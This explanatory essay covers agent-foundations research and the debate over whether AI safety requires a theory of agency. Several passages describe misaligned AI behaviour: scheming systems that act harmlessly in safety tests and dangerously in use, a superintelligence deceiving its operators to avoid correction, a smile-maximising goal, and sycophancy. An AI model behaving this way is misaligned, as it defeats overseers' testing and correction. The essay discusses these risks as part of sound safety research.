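# What agent-foundations research assumes about AI timelines and paradigms

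## What is agent-foundations research, and what does it assume about the future?

Agent-foundations research is theoretical work on what agents are and how they should reason and decide, done in the hope of making advanced AI safe. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps one day an AI system that runs a company. The field produces mostly definitions, theorems and lists of unsolved problems, and it borrows more from logic, probability theory and philosophy than from software engineering. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* described the aim as "developing the basic conceptual tools and theory" most likely to help engineers later, on the grounds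 that nobody knew much about how such AI would work.

The wider problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes it as the problem of creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The field worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and whatever follows it. Definitions of AGI differ, so a forecast date means little without the definition it uses. The introduction to MIRI's agenda, reproduced in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda link*, discusses future agents at or above "human-level general intelligence" and then superintelligent ones. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for the latter, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every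 field".

That agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, puts four topics under the heading of highly reliable agent designs. Logical uncertainty is about how to reason about mathematical facts you have not yet proved. Decision theory covers how to choose when others can predict or copy you. Realistic world-models covers how to model a world that contains you, which later work includes in "embedded agency". Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is about how to trust a successor smarter than yourself.

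### A distant digit of pi

A reasoner that has not had time to compute the 87,653rd digit of pi would naturally give a probability of one in ten to the claim that the digit is a 7, but doing so violates standard probability theory.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why probability theory doesn't let a reasoner be uncertain about a digit it hasn't computed. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies, in the logician's sense, that the digit is a 7, so the reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is anything else, the claim that it is a 7 contradicts arithmetic and must get probability 0. The reasoner can therefore assign only 0 or 1, and choosing between them takes the computation it hasn't done. Bayes' theorem doesn't help, because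 it governs learning from observation, and here thinking alone ought to change the reasoner's mind.

Their proposal treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices on a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. A slow theorem-prover works through the consequences of some axioms, and its proofs gradually settle the bets. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth is bounded below but not above, when assessed on every day and under every outcome that the proofs up to that day leave open. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no efficient trader) can exploit its prices.

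Now take a series of claims, each of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", about digits so remote that the reasoner must name a price long before it can compute them. (Garrabrant and colleagues pick the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows absurdly fast.) Suppose the price keeps falling to 5 cents. A trader can buy a share when that happens, wait for the theorem-prover to settle it, and buy again. About one share in ten pays out, so a share that costs 5 cents returns 10 on average. By never holding more than one unsettled share at a time the trader keeps its risk bounded, while its profits grow without limit. If the price keeps rising to 15 cents, a trader who sells wins in the same way. An inexploitable market therefore has to settle at 10 cents. In general, if a sequence of claims $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ is easy to write down, each claim is decidable, and the sequence looks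 random with frequency $p$ to every efficient test (including tests that use the market's own prices), then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = p,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$. Once the theorem-prover reaches a particular digit, the price of that claim moves to 0 or 1. The 10% does rest on an assumption, that no efficient method predicts those digits, and nobody has proved it.

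The main theorem is that logical inductors exist and that a computer program can be one. The construction combines a growing set of traders, and a market-maker searches for prices at which they collectively earn almost nothing. The resulting algorithm has 12 of the 17 properties the paper lists as desirable in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Its designers aimed for only two, that a program can compute it and that efficient traders can't exploit it, but many of the others follow from the second. For example, the algorithm assigns high probability to theorems that fit an easily generated pattern well before anyone could prove them one by one.

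Logical induction does not provide a usable tool. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and the running time is only part of the reason. They also prove that no computable function can bound how long one must wait before the price of a provable sentence gets close to a dollar. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any given sentence has a proof by waiting that long and checking the price, and no program can decide that in general. The guarantees also concern the long run, so an algorithm whose prices were all badly wrong on day 23 could still be a logical inductor. Users also cannot make the algorithm concentrate on one question. The paper invites comparison with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal that no computer can run but whose basic method (consult many experts, reward the accurate ones, penalise complexity)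 is widespread in practical statistics. When the paper appeared, it was an open question whether logical induction would lead to practical methods in the same way.

### Choosing, being inside the world, and trusting a successor

The paper leaves another gap, which matters for decision theory. A logical inductor isn't guaranteed to have sensible beliefs about what would follow if something provably false were true. A deterministic program choosing between actions needs such beliefs about itself, because it will take one action and provably won't take the others.

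Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the trouble with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program that knows its own source code. It looks for a proof of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", takes the 5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10. But let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. That makes P true, since its first half is correct and its second half is a conditional about something that never happens, which logic counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can work this out. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation:

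$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P,$$

with $\Box$ for "it is provable that". If one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds its proof and takes the 5. More thinking doesn't rescue it. Computing expected values instead of proofs runs into a different wall, because the probability of a result given an action that the agent is certain not to take is zero divided by zero.

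Deciding rationally is harder when an agent can be copied or predicted. Suppose two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences. Philosophers still disagree about whether one robot should reason as though its decision determines what both do. The answer determines how a rational agent acts in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where each of two copies can cooperate or betray the other. Software can easily encounter exact copies of itself, which people seldom do.

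Demski and Garrabrant trace all of these to one condition, which they call embedded agency, and treat the other topics as parts of it. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the screen and presses buttons from outside the game, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. AIXI is a good theoretical model of an agent like him. It is Marcus Hutter's formula for an agent that weighs all computable environments, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the worlds it considers. Emmy has no clean boundary of inputs and outputs, is too small to store a complete model of her world, and is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself or break. Bayesian reasoning starts from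 a list of possible worlds and crosses off the refuted ones. Many of its guarantees require the true world to be on the list, so they don't apply to Emmy, whose world is too large for her to include.

Vingean reflection concerns what Emmy does when she builds something smarter than herself. She can't check its plans step by step, because if she could foresee them all she would not need it. She might try to prove that whatever it concludes is true, but Löb's theorem again prevents this. A consistent proof system cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, and proving this about a stronger system is harder still. Logical inductors avoid part of this problem by using degrees of trust. They learn to give their future beliefs more weight than their present ones, without needing a proof that the future beliefs are right. Extending this to a separate and much more capable agent is a further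 problem.

### How this differs from training and testing models

Developers today build AI by deep learning, which none of the above mentions. They take a large neural network, a formula with a huge number of adjustable values, and run it on examples. An algorithm called gradient descent works out how a small change in each value would alter the network's error, adjusts all the values slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training sets the values, so nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network decides. For language models, the usual first task is predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large bodies of text. As *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out, nothing in that objective gives a model an understanding of human values, so developers then train it further on demonstrations and on human ratings of its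 answers.

Most alignment work measures the behavior of a trained neural network and then retrains it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a recent example in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the retraining. They tackled one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In an early trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 training examples and brought its alignment scores near those of the released model. The experimenters measured ten known faults and caution that the finding does not directly carry over to alignment as a whole.

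Unlike the theorem about pi, the experiment yields a number for a real system, but that number covers only the faults somebody thought to measure. The theorem covers every reasoner that meets a definition, even on questions nobody has thought of yet, though no working system meets that definition. Researchers outside MIRI's circle are also dissatisfied with the experimental kind of result. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, complain that work on today's AI agents is "overwhelmingly engineering-driven" and that nobody can say under what conditions a long-running agent stays on task. But they look to cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and control, and want a theory that engineers can apply to present systems.

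### Three conditions

Agent-foundations research must meet three conditions to make advanced AI safer. The theory must be usable before the systems it is meant for arrive (the time condition). Safety must require such a theory, meaning that testing and adjusting systems would not be enough without it (the necessity condition). The theory must also apply to the kind of system people build, whether by deep learning or by some later method (the paradigm condition). A theory that only helped a little would still be worth something, but the field's founders had a stronger case in mind. If each condition had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold only one time in eight. They probably aren't independent, because a longer wait gives theorists more time but also gives the method of building AI more time to change, towards the theory or away from it.

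A research programme can rationally depend on a future that its own researchers think unlikely. The expected value of work aimed at a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by how much the work would change the outcome if it came about. For example, a researcher might give a 20% chance to AGI being more than twenty years off and 80% to its coming sooner. She thinks her work has a 5% chance of proving decisive in the slow case and a 0.1% chance in the fast one. The slow case then adds 1% to the overall chance that her work is decisive and the fast case adds 0.08%, so more than nine-tenths of the expected value comes from a future she doesn't expect. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common to any slow research.) If she later cuts the probability of the slow case from 20% to 5%, the expected value of her work falls by about two-thirds, even though she expected fast progress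 all along.

This kind of dependence is easy to leave unstated, because a reader can check every proof in *Logical Induction* without forming a view on when AGI will arrive. The assumptions matter when the work is meant to improve safety. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that AI scientists will find it easier to design reliable systems if they can relate their practical shortcuts to an ideal algorithm that is known to behave well. For this to improve safety, scientists must still be designing the systems when the theory is ready, reliability must require more than testing can provide, and the systems must contain something that can be related to a logical inductor. These conditions are easier to overlook because the same work could also serve economics or the study of mathematical reasoning, where none of them matter. The way researchers talk may also contribute, since they usually give a best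 guess when asked when AGI will come, but describe a world in which their research succeeds when asked why it matters, and that need not be the world they predicted.

Research programmes sometimes state their assumptions about timelines. In a report on a later project that sought foundations for AI other than gradient descent, MIRI (2020) wrote that the field was "working under a deadline". MIRI had lost hope in the project partly because progress was slow relative to how far off it thought AGI might be.

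## Would making advanced AI safe require a theory of agency?

MIRI's researchers worried that engineers could build advanced AI without a theory of agency and would then be unable to make it safe. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in MIRI's agenda that systems assembled from poorly understood rules of thumb might reach superintelligence "for reasons we don't quite understand", and that attempts to align such systems afterwards would probably fail. Soares later said he would worry noticeably less if building advanced AI did require the theory, presumably because anyone who built it would then already have the theory.

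The case that safety requires the theory runs roughly as follows.

1. A very capable AI system could do damage that nobody can undo, so its developers need strong grounds for confidence before they run it.
2. In use the system will face conditions that differ from its tests, and some of those differences will come from its own capability.
3. Good test results therefore don't carry over to use with the confidence that the stakes demand.
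4. Where tests can't supply that confidence, an understanding of why the system behaves well has to.
5. This understanding must include a general theory of how agents reason and decide.

To illustrate how a system's behavior in tests can differ from its behavior in use, Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. The experiment used a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by keeping the variants that score best, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, so it scored well only because there were computers in the room. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligent system to find much stranger shortcuts. They also expect it, by default, to have reasons to deceive its operators, since it could reach almost any goal more easily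 with more resources and with nobody trying to change it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also raises the possibility of such deception, which it calls scheming, where an AI behaves harmlessly to pass its safety tests and dangerously once in use. If future systems could do that, passing a safety test would be even weaker evidence than it is now.

Many people with no interest in agent foundations would accept the argument up to this point. *Safety Cases* (2024) grades sixteen arguments a developer might give that a system is safe, based on how soon someone could make each argument, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would extend to very powerful AI. None gets the top grade on all three. Strong arguments that extend to very powerful systems will probably need new research, but that research need not be about agency. *Mapping Technical Safety Research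 at AI Companies* lists both agent foundations and Guaranteed Safe AI, a separate programme that tries to specify safe outcomes rigorously and then prove mathematically that a given system meets the specification. Someone could accept the first four premises and pursue only Guaranteed Safe AI.

The argument therefore depends most on the last premise, which the agenda defends mainly by explaining what a formal understanding consists of. Developers need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why this particular system should solve it. Theorists can start on the first part now, but the second has to wait until somebody has a design. The problem is about agents because the system is an agent that learns about and acts in a world that contains it.

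Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, gave a more specific argument in a post on the motivations for MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which is research towards AI whose reasoning people understand well enough to rely on. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the post. Taylor separates the reasoning that a system's designers understand as an algorithm from the reasoning inside its learned parts. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, understood the search through possible moves but did not have the same understanding of how the neural network proposed moves. She argues that the first AI systems able to change the course of the world will have to be good at choosing actions by their consequences. On her account, ordinary development won't put that skill in the part the designers understand, so it will develop in the learned part, probably along with a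 goal that nobody picked. One way to avoid this is to find the principles of good planning first and build AI around them.

Taylor also names other ways advanced AI might be made safe without a theory of agency. People could do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, the understood part of a system might stay in control as systems improve, or someone might work out how to align a messy system whose planning happens in a learned part. MIRI's focus on particular topics such as decision theory is the part of the case that most needs an argument, but Taylor concedes that it rests mostly on intuitions that are hard to argue for explicitly.

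### Safety from the start, or later at a higher price

On 27 October 2013, five people argued about this question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, met Holden Karnofsky, who jointly ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist there and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript and a list of their disagreements that all five had approved.

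Yudkowsky had never had much hope of making an AGI project's AI safe by handing the project results thirty years later, on the verge of disaster. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser drew a comparison with autopilot software, whose engineers put extra effort into the design so that its architecture lets them guarantee limits on what the program does. He guessed that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms, with an architecture nothing like autopilot software's.

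Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add it. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but requires persuading many more people to do it. If he is right, "necessary" is the wrong word for a theory of agency, because the work needed to make a system safe depends on when that work begins. Retraining a finished model would then take more technical work to achieve what an early theory might have achieved with less.

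Yudkowsky replied that this understates how much the order of design matters. A designer who starts from a safe architecture knows which parts can be opaque. He would accept a vision module that had learned from data, or a theorem-prover of any origin, as long as its proofs could be checked and it wasn't hostile. But a designer who starts from powerful opaque parts probably won't find a safe architecture to put on top of them. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and especially those that let the system modify itself, because a single bad modification could permanently change its goals.

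They then argued about what tests can guarantee. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a statistical guarantee for exactly what it covers. If you draw a thousand times from a barrel whose contents never change, and nothing goes wrong, the next draw has less than about one chance in a thousand of going wrong. Ten thousand runs in simulation followed by one in the real world are not like this, because the last run comes from a different barrel. In symbols, let $q$ be the share of situations in use that had no counterpart in the tests. Then

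$$P(\text{failure}) = (1-q)\,p_{\text{familiar}} + q\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

Further testing of the same kind lowers $p_{\text{familiar}}$ but does not change the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that one situation in a hundred is new and the system fails in a tenth of those. Its failure rate then stays above one in a thousand however long the testing continues. Judging whether the system is safe therefore depends on what anyone can know about $p_{\text{new}}$.

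Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, and a system that can't cope with change won't reach even sub-human intelligence, so a capable system has already survived many such changes. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. It makes people happy while that is the only way it can make them smile, but once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything in smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt thought this AI was strangely brittle, since anything so capable would surely know the difference between happiness and a smile. Yudkowsky agreed that it would, but said the programmers were wrong, who had seen ten thousand good outcomes and had no way to tell which of the two goals had produced them.

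He added a point about beliefs and values that seems to me^ the best thing in the transcript.

A false belief leads to failed predictions that the healthy parts of the system can detect, but a wrong goal leads to none, so in his phrase "reality doesn't bite back". If that is right, Steinhardt's argument from robustness holds only for competence, and a system could get steadily better at coping with new situations while pursuing the wrong goal in all of them.

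Developers can correct some wrong goals by having people rate a model's answers and training the model on those ratings. This works only if the wrong goal shows up in an answer and the raters recognise it. Yudkowsky also expected that an AI that learned what people agree with would learn a category that includes every way of fooling them. Sycophancy in today's language models looks like a mild case of this problem.

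The two sides disagreed less about proof than it first seemed. Muehlhauser compared the effort to sending a robot to Mars, which combines statistical testing, proofs about some components, and spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that the rover's designers could count on a very restricted environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." But Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the system's reasoning, not its environment. One example was a proof that each time the system modifies itself, it can expect to reason better without running a new, independent risk of error.

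Karnofsky accepted that the philosophical problems would need solving but thought 2013 was too early to try. He said it would be better to work on them when researchers could experiment on actual AI systems, and that pure theory was a poor substitute. Yudkowsky feared that by the time such experiments were possible, there might be no time left to do them, and that AI systems capable of helping might not be safe to consult.

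### Learning from people instead

Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI when Taylor wrote, gave the name "prosaic alignment" to work on aligning systems built with present methods, without waiting for new principles of intelligence. He proposed training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He argued that the system would need only a rough idea of what people want. Even a vague model of human beings includes the fact that they would not approve of being killed, and a system that starts anywhere near the right interpretation will ask its user questions and avoid manipulating the answers, which brings it closer to that interpretation. Christiano pictured the right behavior as the middle of a wide crater of acceptable behaviors, so a system only has to start somewhere inside it.

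This objection denies that small design errors lead to catastrophe, a claim MIRI's argument needs to show that a theory is indispensable. But the objection assumes that the system acts on its rough idea of what people want. Soares and Fallenstein had already distinguished understanding what was intended from acting on it, noting that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

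Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, weighed the two approaches in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing formal theories of reasoning were unsatisfying, that some mistakes in an advanced system's design would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of what the system was doing that gave grounds for confidence. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or predict a problem in a real AI system. He also noticed that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about HRAD. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews left the impression that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical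 research.

Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if it reached a high level of maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research, especially work like Christiano's. The drop shows that he was far from believing the theory was necessary, because other research would not reduce the value of a theory that nothing could replace. Both estimates also assume the theory matures, so they leave out the chance that it arrives too late.

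He acknowledged a weakness in his evidence. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet it had few advocates among professional philosophers, so a lack of advocates doesn't prove much. He still wanted some HRAD work to continue, because a 10% chance was worth having and hardly anyone else would fund it.

Soares replied that MIRI wasn't asking for bug-free code or a proof of safety. He compared the mistakes he had in mind to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which looked trivial but was still causing security holes decades later. He thought a careful AGI project would most likely fail by not reaching AGI, or by reaching a point where its system was plainly misaligned and nobody could repair it in a reasonable time. In the second case, testing would reveal the fault, but the developers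 wouldn't understand the system well enough to remove it. Dewey expected researchers to learn from early failures of this sort whether they needed deeper theory after all. Whether they would learn this soon enough depends on how long the repair takes and whether other developers wait.

### How much the theory would have to deliver

The claim that highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) are necessary is hard to judge partly because it can mean several things. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Issa Rice (posting as riceissa, 2020) tried to find out which meaning people were arguing about. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four meanings in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

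The most modest is that the research is of some use, for instance because it reveals ways in which an AI with a flawed decision procedure could go wrong. This says nothing about necessity. A stronger version, which MIRI's staff seem to have held most often, is that the research clears up confusion, and that people who are still confused about agency have no hope of aligning an advanced AI. Here the final theory need not be precise or even complete. The remaining two versions ask for a precise theory. In one, it allows somebody to build an agent from the ground up and to know how it reasons. In the other, it allows them to take any agent at all, including one that came out of a training process nobody understands, and predict roughly what it will do. Rice and Manheim write the difference with quantifiers. If $P(x)$ means that we can understand and predict how the AI system $x$ will act, then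 the builder needs

$$\exists x\,P(x) \quad\text{and the predictor needs}\quad \forall x\,P(x).$$

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, thought the predictor's version too ambitious. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding what arbitrary programs will do, so one would at least have to restrict the kind of agent. John Wentworth, another theorist, replied to the same post that he was mainly working towards predicting arbitrary agents and expected the problem to be solvable.

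The version about confusion is easier to believe, but Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that it could support much. He argued that imprecise theories, like those in economics and psychology, can guide work one step away but not further, while physics supports long chains of inference. HRAD is two steps from a safe AGI, because it has to inform machine learning, which then has to produce the AGI. Shah made an exception for confusions about AI itself. The belief that "we could just unplug it" is a mistake about the system in question, so correcting it helps immediately.

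There is a squeeze here that I don't see a defender of necessity escaping easily.

Researchers can more plausibly finish a theory of agency that only has to clarify ideas about AI, but they are also more likely to be able to get that clarity in other ways. They might get it by examining real systems, or from Christiano's attempts to break hard judgements into small steps that people can check. A theory precise enough to build AI from would be much harder to find or to replace with other work.

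Kosoy ranks alignment plans by how much theory supports them. The best would have a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or a solid body of evidence that the algorithm meets the definition, much as in cryptography. The second best would have a provably aligned algorithm that is too slow to run and a practical one that resembles it. The third would have enough theory to model every way the system could fail, with informal arguments that a given design avoids them. She wrote that a sane civilisation would build no AGI until it had the first kind, but that in the actual one, people should use the best plan that is ready before competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. On this view, plans can have more or less theory behind them, and doing without it raises the risk by an amount that nobody has measured.

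### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo attributed the continuing disagreement among clever people to "realism about rationality", a phrase of his that *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, dates to September 2018. He thought that enthusiasts for agent foundations took intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists can define in an equation and prove things about. Because human minds and neural networks are messy, he suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness. Biology makes no sense without fitness, but biologists can't give it a similar mathematical treatment because it depends on practically everything about an organism and its surroundings.

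Abram Demski, who co-wrote the account of embedded agency, rejected this description of his view. He placed himself nearer to the fitness end and said this made little difference. He argued that biologists who lacked the theory of evolution should want it, even though fitness is a loose concept. Shah answered that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them, even if the theory of fitness is fascinating.

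Ngo later narrowed his doubt to whether a theory of intelligence, if one existed, would make sense in the limit of perfect rationality, where he thought MIRI did most of its work. He wasn't sure that imagining organisms with arbitrarily long lives or arbitrarily many offspring would have helped anyone come up with the theory of evolution. The economist Thomas Malthus had arguably done something similar with populations, but the key insights may have come mainly from observing actual organisms. Demski partly agreed, but objected to the example of logical induction, which is meant to describe a reasoner with limited computing power. He thought MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality and was trying to make it more realistic. By 2020 Ngo said he welcomed work on clearing up confusion and only wished it drew more on cognitive science and less on logic.

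This dispute is about whether researchers can get a precise theory, though people have often treated it as being about whether safety needs one. If intelligence is like fitness, and so has no precise theory, but safety still requires one, then Ngo's doubts would be a reason not to build AI, even by other means. His scepticism counts against the need for a precise theory only when combined with a positive reason to think that rough understanding will do, such as Christiano's crater.

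### Chess, rockets and steam

Both sides appeal to the history of engineering. Soares and Fallenstein take Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess as their model. Shannon described an ideal player that lists every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards to find the best first move. No computer can do this for a whole game, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their practical shortcuts are approximating. The idea wasn't obvious beforehand. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued, in an otherwise sophisticated essay, that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board.

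In computer chess, theory did come first, and it took the form that agent-foundations researchers hope to supply, an ideal that requires too much computation to run but guides the practical work. But chess is weak evidence about safety because it lacks the conditions that are supposed to make theory indispensable. Its rules are fixed and fully known, a test game is the same as a real one, and a lost game harms nobody.

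In Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), people who have powerful flying machines but no calculus assume that they can reach the Moon by pointing at it and correcting as they go. In Rice and Manheim's account of the analogy, trying to align AI without understanding agency is like attempting a Moon flight before anyone has invented calculus or Newtonian physics. The analogy illustrates well how an idealised problem can matter to a practical one. But while spaceflight engineers relied on Newtonian physics to choose a trajectory, they got their engines to work largely through trial and error, including explosions. The analogy doesn't establish whether alignment is more like choosing a trajectory or building an engine.

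Steam engines were in use for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824. Thermodynamics grew out of the attempt to understand machines that already worked. Boiler explosions killed a great many people through the nineteenth century, and engineers made boilers safer mostly with pressure tests, safety valves, inspection and better metal rather than thermodynamics.

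People made steam boilers tolerably safe by trial and error, so safety doesn't always require theory first. This worked because an explosion left everyone else alive to inspect the wreckage, and because the next boiler was much like the last. The argument that AI safety requires a theory of agency depends on neither being true of very capable AI. People who accept that claim will find the boiler analogy irrelevant, and people who reject it will find the rocket analogy irrelevant, so the choice of analogy mostly reflects premises they already held.

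### Two results from September 2026

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2026. It reached this result without a finished theory of agency, which nobody has, using the kind of methods Christiano had in mind. Steinhardt and Amodei were right, at least up to this level of capability, that systems trained on data could come to behave acceptably across a very wide range of situations.

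In the same month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. So present methods can still leave a leading developer with a model it does not trust enough to release. This looks like the failure Soares thought likely, where developers can see that something is wrong. But the tests also worked, and OpenAI avoided the damage because it could still decide to stop.

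Neither result tests the disputed premise, which concerns systems so capable that tests no longer represent the conditions they are used in and their failures can't be reversed. A low risk estimate for one model applies only to that model, and it rests on evidence that would be unreliable if a more capable model were scheming. A cancelled release shows that one attempt fell short, but it gives no reason to think a theory of agency was missing, since retraining might be enough.

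Those who think a theory of agency is necessary still can't fairly dismiss all evidence from systems short of superintelligence. When Steinhardt asked in 2013 why coping with change should be a fundamentally different problem for a superintelligent system, Yudkowsky said that the problems were similar at a deep enough level, and that this was the only reason for hope. If so, each new generation of models provides some evidence. If tests on one generation keep predicting well how the next, more capable one behaves in use, the gap between test conditions and later use is smaller than Yudkowsky feared. If the surprises get larger as capability grows, he was right to distrust the tests. One reassuring report and one cancelled release are too little evidence to show which is happening.

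## How much does the payoff depend on when advanced AI arrives?

Even if safety requires a theory of agency, the theory helps only if someone finishes it before the systems it is meant for arrive. Nobody knows when either will happen. In November 2026 a well-known group of forecasters moved its estimate for the arrival of such systems, meaning AI that can take over AI research, to 2027. Hardly anyone forecasts when the theory will be ready.

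### Why extra people may not speed up theory

In a toy model by Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces and done at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years are serial work. They consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in, because each step needs the result of the one before.

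Four people can work on the slow pieces in parallel while another 36 do the remaining 900 person-years of work in the same 25 years. Adding people beyond these 40 would not bring the end date forward, because the work within each slow piece is serial and still takes 25 years, even though it makes up only a tenth of the total labour.

Soares was answering researchers who make AI more capable and defend this by saying that their work helps alignment even more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and one such project immediately completes all 900 person-years of divisible work but brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives a year before the serial pieces are finished, so the project has done more harm than good.

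The numbers are made up, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. He argues that theory is more serial than work that stays close to observing present systems, which is easier to divide because many people can probe a model at once. Theory depends on finding the right concepts, and in his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often grows up around slightly wrong ones. Replacing them takes a new generation that has learned the old framework but is young enough to look for another. Even 25 years seems fast to him for several such replacements.

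One of his examples, general relativity, supports him only in part. Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity, and he had the final equations in 1915, so the work he had to do in sequence took eight years. But he relied on the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann introduced in 1854. If the sequence includes developing that mathematics, it took sixty-one years. Nobody knows how much of the mathematics for a theory of agency already exists.

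The model may also be too pessimistic. Some work that looks serial is a search for the right approach, which groups can do in parallel. If nobody knows which of ten approaches will work, ten groups that try one each will usually succeed sooner than one group that tries them in turn, so extra people help until someone finds the right approach. The model also leaves out any serial steps in building AGI. If there are some, extra money and staff will bring AGI forward less than Soares fears. Epoch AI has published a similar argument that research can't be divided without limit, even when AI systems do it.

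### Soares's marks for MIRI

Soares also left one of the few records of how fast agent-foundations research has moved. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives his scores for its progress on five topics in 2015 and 2016, along with his earlier predictions and his expectations for 2017. A 1 means "limited progress", a 3 "modest progress" and a 5 "sizable progress".

| Topic | 2015 predicted | 2015 score | 2016 predicted | 2016 score | 2017 predicted |
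|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

(Naturalized induction is learning by an embedded agent. Error tolerance means designing systems that people can still correct after getting something wrong, and value specification means telling a system what people want.)

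Five of the ten scores match the predictions. The scores can't really be added, and MIRI warns that three "limited" scores are not worth one "modest" score. If they are added anyway, the misses cancel, with predictions and scores both totaling 13 for 2015 and 15 for 2016.

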